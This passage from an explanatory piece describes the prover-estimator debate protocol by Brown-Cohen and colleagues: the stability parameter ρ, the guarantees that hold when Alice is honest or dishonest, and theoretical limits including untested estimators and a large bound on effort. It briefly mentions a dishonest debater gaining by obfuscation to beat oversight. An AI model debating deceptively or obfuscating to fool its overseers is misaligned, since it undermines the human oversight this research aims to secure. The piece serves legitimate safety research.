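Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose eight of 12 studies are favourable. Overturning two of the eight, chosen at random, leaves six, which is not a majority. Each favourable study then has a one in four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 1 percent chance of being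 wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

If Alice is honest, can answer all the smaller claims and has a stable way of dividing her argument, she can win whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob can limit her average reward even when her argument is unstable. Buhl and colleagues note that without stability, the method gives no answer rather than a false one. This is the safer way to fail, but some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs, may be too unstable to pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical claims and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

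These guarantees are theoretical. The paper reports no experiments with language models, so it doesn't show whether trained estimators would give probabilities good enough to keep a debater from gaining by obfuscation. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof's method of constructing it requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. For ten claims, that factor is more than a billion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.
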